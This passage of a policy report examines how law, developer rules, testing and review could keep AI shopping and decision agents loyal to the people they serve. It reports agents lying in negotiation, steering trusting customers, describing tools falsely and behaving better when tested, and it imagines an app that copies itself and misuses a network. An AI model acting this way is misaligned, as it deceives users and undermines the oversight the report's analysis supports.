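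The distortion can be the technique's aim or its effect, so the ban may reach an agent that learned to manipulate people without anyone asking it to. The bigger limit is that the harm must be significant. A therapy chatbot that encourages a recovering addict to take heroin would probably meet that requirement, but a shop agent that talks a customer into a £40 warranty probably wouldn't, even if it did so a million times.

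Smaller losses come under consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive selling, and the practice only has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision. A retailer whose agent falsely writes "only two left" already breaks the law, just as it would if a human employee wrote it. The law is harder to apply when the message is true but the agent shows it only to customers who panic.

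Existing rules also have a gap when software does the buying. EU consumer law assumes that a human makes the purchasing decision, according to *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. A sponsored listing that would not mislead an average person may still mislead an AI agent shopping for them.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced a proposal on 11 November that would address part of this gap. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would ban any company selling to consumers online from using interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate them, whereas today's comparable ban covers only online platforms. In cases that affect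 much of the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after they entered into force.

The newest part concerns agents that make contracts for consumers. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech magazine CIOtrends, describes these provisions. A company that offers such an agent would have to let the consumer choose between three levels of autonomy at first use, and change the choice at any time. Each level has a weakness that earlier experiments revealed:

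| The consumer's choice | Evidence about its weakness |
|---|---|
| Confirm every contract | People who approved actions one by one still allowed about 40% of those that went beyond their task |
| Confirm only some contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price | People who wrote rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who approved actions as they came up |
| Confirm nothing | In Anthropic's office market, an agent bought its user a snowboard he already owned |

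Before asking for approval, the agent would have to show the price and the seller's identity. That helps a shopper judge the offer she sees, but not the offers the agent rejected. The proposal also includes a duty to inform consumers, intended to stop agents from becoming what Dolejš calls "double agents".

Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too little or too much. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. The three levels of autonomy support this argument, since the shopper has to decide how closely to supervise an agent before she has seen it make a mistake. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal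 would protect people well when AI agents are involved. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in its statement *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that the proposal duplicates existing rules after the Commission had promised to cut red tape.

The Commission also rejected or dropped some stronger measures. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities in its impact assessment. The article on advertising protects minors and restricts the use of sensitive data, but does not include that ban. The limits on personalised prices protect only minors and vulnerable consumers, and only if the seller knows with reasonable certainty who they are.

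### American rules

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. Small losses to many people can count as substantial, so this test may suit commission steering better than the EU AI Act does. But Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the FTC's AI cases in 2024 were about companies exaggerating what their products could do. It is unclear how the FTC would treat an agent that works as advertised but favours its maker's partners.

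In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register their agents with the FTC and would prohibit conduct that benefits the provider at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft when Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote about it in August. They support its plan for technical standards on agents' identity and authority, but note that the draft would not require companies to follow those standards.

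States have passed narrower laws. Since 2019, California has prohibited companies from using a bot that hides its artificial identity to mislead someone into buying something. A retailer can comply by labelling the bot, whatever the bot recommends. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that the new version narrows companies' obligations to transparency alone and limits consumers' rights over automated decisions.

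Lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap, because shoppers can't sue over steering they never learn about, and those who do find out may have lost only a few pounds. Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore require companies to report to the FTC unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from users' instructions.

### Limits that developers set

A retailer usually rents its model from a developer, which can train the model to follow limits that the retailer's instructions cannot remove. These limits directly restrict what a deployer can make an agent do, and they require no new law.

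Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets deployers restrict and adjust what Claude does. A shop, for example, can tell it to discuss only the shop's products. But deployers may not turn Claude against users. Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, pressure people through false urgency, or help a company break consumer protection law. It also should not deceive anyone it interacts with, including by creating misleading impressions through true statements and selective framing. That would rule out much of the chatbots' behavior in the eBook experiment, where they persuaded people mostly through slanted descriptions.

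OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Desai and Riedl examine the February 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised. Its chain of command ranks the deployer's instructions above the user's, subject to OpenAI's own rules. In one example, a customer asks a shop's assistant to sell her a competitor's product. The assistant declines and offers to describe the shop's similar products, which OpenAI labels compliant. Desai and Riedl conclude that such an agent would legally be the shop's agent, not the customer's. A human shop assistant might answer the same way, so the example is not alarming in itself. The danger is greater when a deployer gives secret instructions to an agent that the user believes is working for her.

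A written rule protects people only as far as training makes the model follow it. In the simulated bargaining, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes lied when its instructions were minimal, so a model's behaviour can differ from the published rule. The developer can also change its rules, and it has an incentive to please the deployers who pay it. A company that dislikes the limits can choose a model with downloadable weights and retrain it.

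### Testing an agent before customers meet it

A retailer can learn more by testing its own agent than by reading the developer's promises. The test needs the same instructions, tools and sales target as the real deployment, because how often a model manipulates in one task is a poor predictor of how often it will in another. The retailer should also check the agent's claims against facts it already has. In the experiment with data tools, the researchers could identify false descriptions because they had run every tool beforehand.

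That experiment also showed why testers need to read what an agent writes to outsiders. A test of honesty towards third parties would collect the agent's product listings and any messages to other companies' agents, then check whether a stranger who relied on them would make a worse choice. It would have to include cases where a false claim would help the agent succeed, because an agent with no reason to lie will pass easily.

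Testers can look for targeted manipulation by sending the same request under different customer profiles and comparing the answers. This would have exposed the chatbot that gave good advice to an open-minded restaurant owner and terrible advice to a trusting one. It works less well when the agent picks its targets by a cue the testers haven't thought of, such as a favourite colour.

The number of conversations a reviewer reads also matters. If an agent mistreats a random 2% of customers, she has to read 149 chats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, or about 3,000 if it mistreats one in a thousand. She also has to recognise the mistreatment, which is difficult when the agent has talked someone out of a booking without saying anything false.

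Retailers can run such tests now, but those that profit from steering may not want the results. The Open Markets Institute therefore recommends that the law require auditing. Auditors would need access to the deployed agent and its instructions, which companies may regard as trade secrets. A capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, so auditors would also need records of real conversations, with customers' privacy protected.

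### Making human review count

Tests reduce the number of bad actions that a person has to catch. The next step is to ask for that person's attention less often and at better moments. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require human consent only where mistakes are severe and hard to reverse, because requiring approval for everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

Desai and Riedl suggest that developers also study when an agent should ask about its authority at the start of a task and when it should ask for confirmation at the end. Early questions are often more useful. A shopper who is asked "Should it fit under a counter?" can influence the search, but by the time the agent asks "Shall I buy this one?" it has already discarded the alternatives. An agent can also steer people through its choice of questions, as the shopping assistant did when it asked only about the sponsored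 product's best feature.

A right to undo a decision requires even less attention from people. Consumers in the EU generally have 14 days to return goods they bought online, without giving a reason. A shopper whose agent buys the wrong washing machine can notice the mistake when the machine arrives, rather than having to spot it in a pop-up beforehand. The right doesn't generally cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it wouldn't help a traveller whose agent picked the hotel that paid the highest commission. It also protects only people who realise they have a bad deal.

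In decisions about people, such as hiring or benefits, the person affected may be better placed to notice an error than the official who approves the decision. That person could use what they know in an appeal to someone who has time to look at the case and authority to change the result. Hearing appeals would cost the office some of the money it saved by automating.

### Protecting human influence across society

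None of these measures would prevent gradual disempowerment if every agent served its principal loyally but the principals no longer needed most people. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. They call for research on how large numbers of agents interact across a whole civilisation, for ways to estimate how disempowered people are, and for efforts to protect human influence.

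Workers' share of national income is easy to track, but it measures money rather than influence. A benefits office could measure influence by recording how often officials overturn the AI system's recommendations and how often appeals succeed. A low rate might mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking. Planting a few known errors would help show which, although it would also mean monitoring the staff. A government could test whether people could still take back control by having a hospital or food distributor run for a day without its AI agents, much as regulators test whether banks could survive a crash. None of these measures would restore influence that people had already lost.

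Governments can also restrict which decisions AI makes. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has limited decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2023 the EU's highest court made it harder to avoid this limit by having someone sign off on whatever the machine recommends. It ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a solely automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Under the ruling, a system's real influence matters as well as who has formal authority, though courts must still judge how much reliance is too much.

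Limits like these ease the competitive trap, because a company that keeps people in a decision no longer loses out to a domestic rival that removes them. It could still lose out to foreign competitors that don't face the same limits. Keeping people in charge can also lead to worse results when AI does the work better. For example, if an AI system made fewer mistakes than doctors, a rule that gave doctors the last word could harm patients.

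Strengthening human institutions is an alternative to reserving decisions for individuals. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have a legal right to a say before an employer introduces technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance. This makes workers less passive, because they can negotiate over what the system measures. It doesn't help customers or self-employed couriers. Shoppers would need a consumer organisation with similar power over the goals of AI sales agents, and no current proposal for a duty of loyalty would create one.

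Anthropic's constitution is meant to preserve a different check. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others who could refuse, and Anthropic asks Claude to refuse in the same way. This responds to the fear that a government could replace disobedient humans with obedient machines. But the check would depend on how a company trains its model, and a government could build a model that never refuses.

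### A company run by AI

A more radical proposal would give AI agents a legal identity. *How to Count AIs* begins with an imagined case set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI app speed up a slow internet connection. The app starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

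The proposed remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate linking the action to the company and, through the company, to a human owner, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Agents would have to register before taking economically significant actions, and businesses would have to check their certificates.

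The A-corp would also give the AI systems that run it assets they could lose. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so one that expects to pay damages has a reason to avoid causing harm, even if it doesn't care about the law. *How to Count AIs* argues that owners' liability alone is not enough, because owners can't fully control or observe what their agents do.

One objection is that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth, and AI systems could end up controlling much of the economy. *How to Count AIs* replies that the profits from automation would otherwise probably go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical sectors, or let them grow only if they had a good record.

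This reply depends on governments continuing to act for their citizens, which the gradual disempowerment hypothesis puts in doubt. The paper also concedes that an owner might let the AI managers of a profitable A-corp spend some of its assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. That would weaken Davidson's argument that humans would keep the income from capital because AI doesn't need to own anything.

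Desai and Riedl object to treating software as an independent actor at all, because companies would use the idea to limit their own liability. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal held Air Canada liable.

Much of the benefit of identifying agents doesn't require an A-corp. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose credentials that would let a bank or shop verify who an agent's user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised it to do. Investigators could trace a harmful action to the company responsible without AI systems managing any property. The credentials wouldn't deter an agent that its deployer couldn't control, but they would give the deployer a strong reason not to release such an agent.
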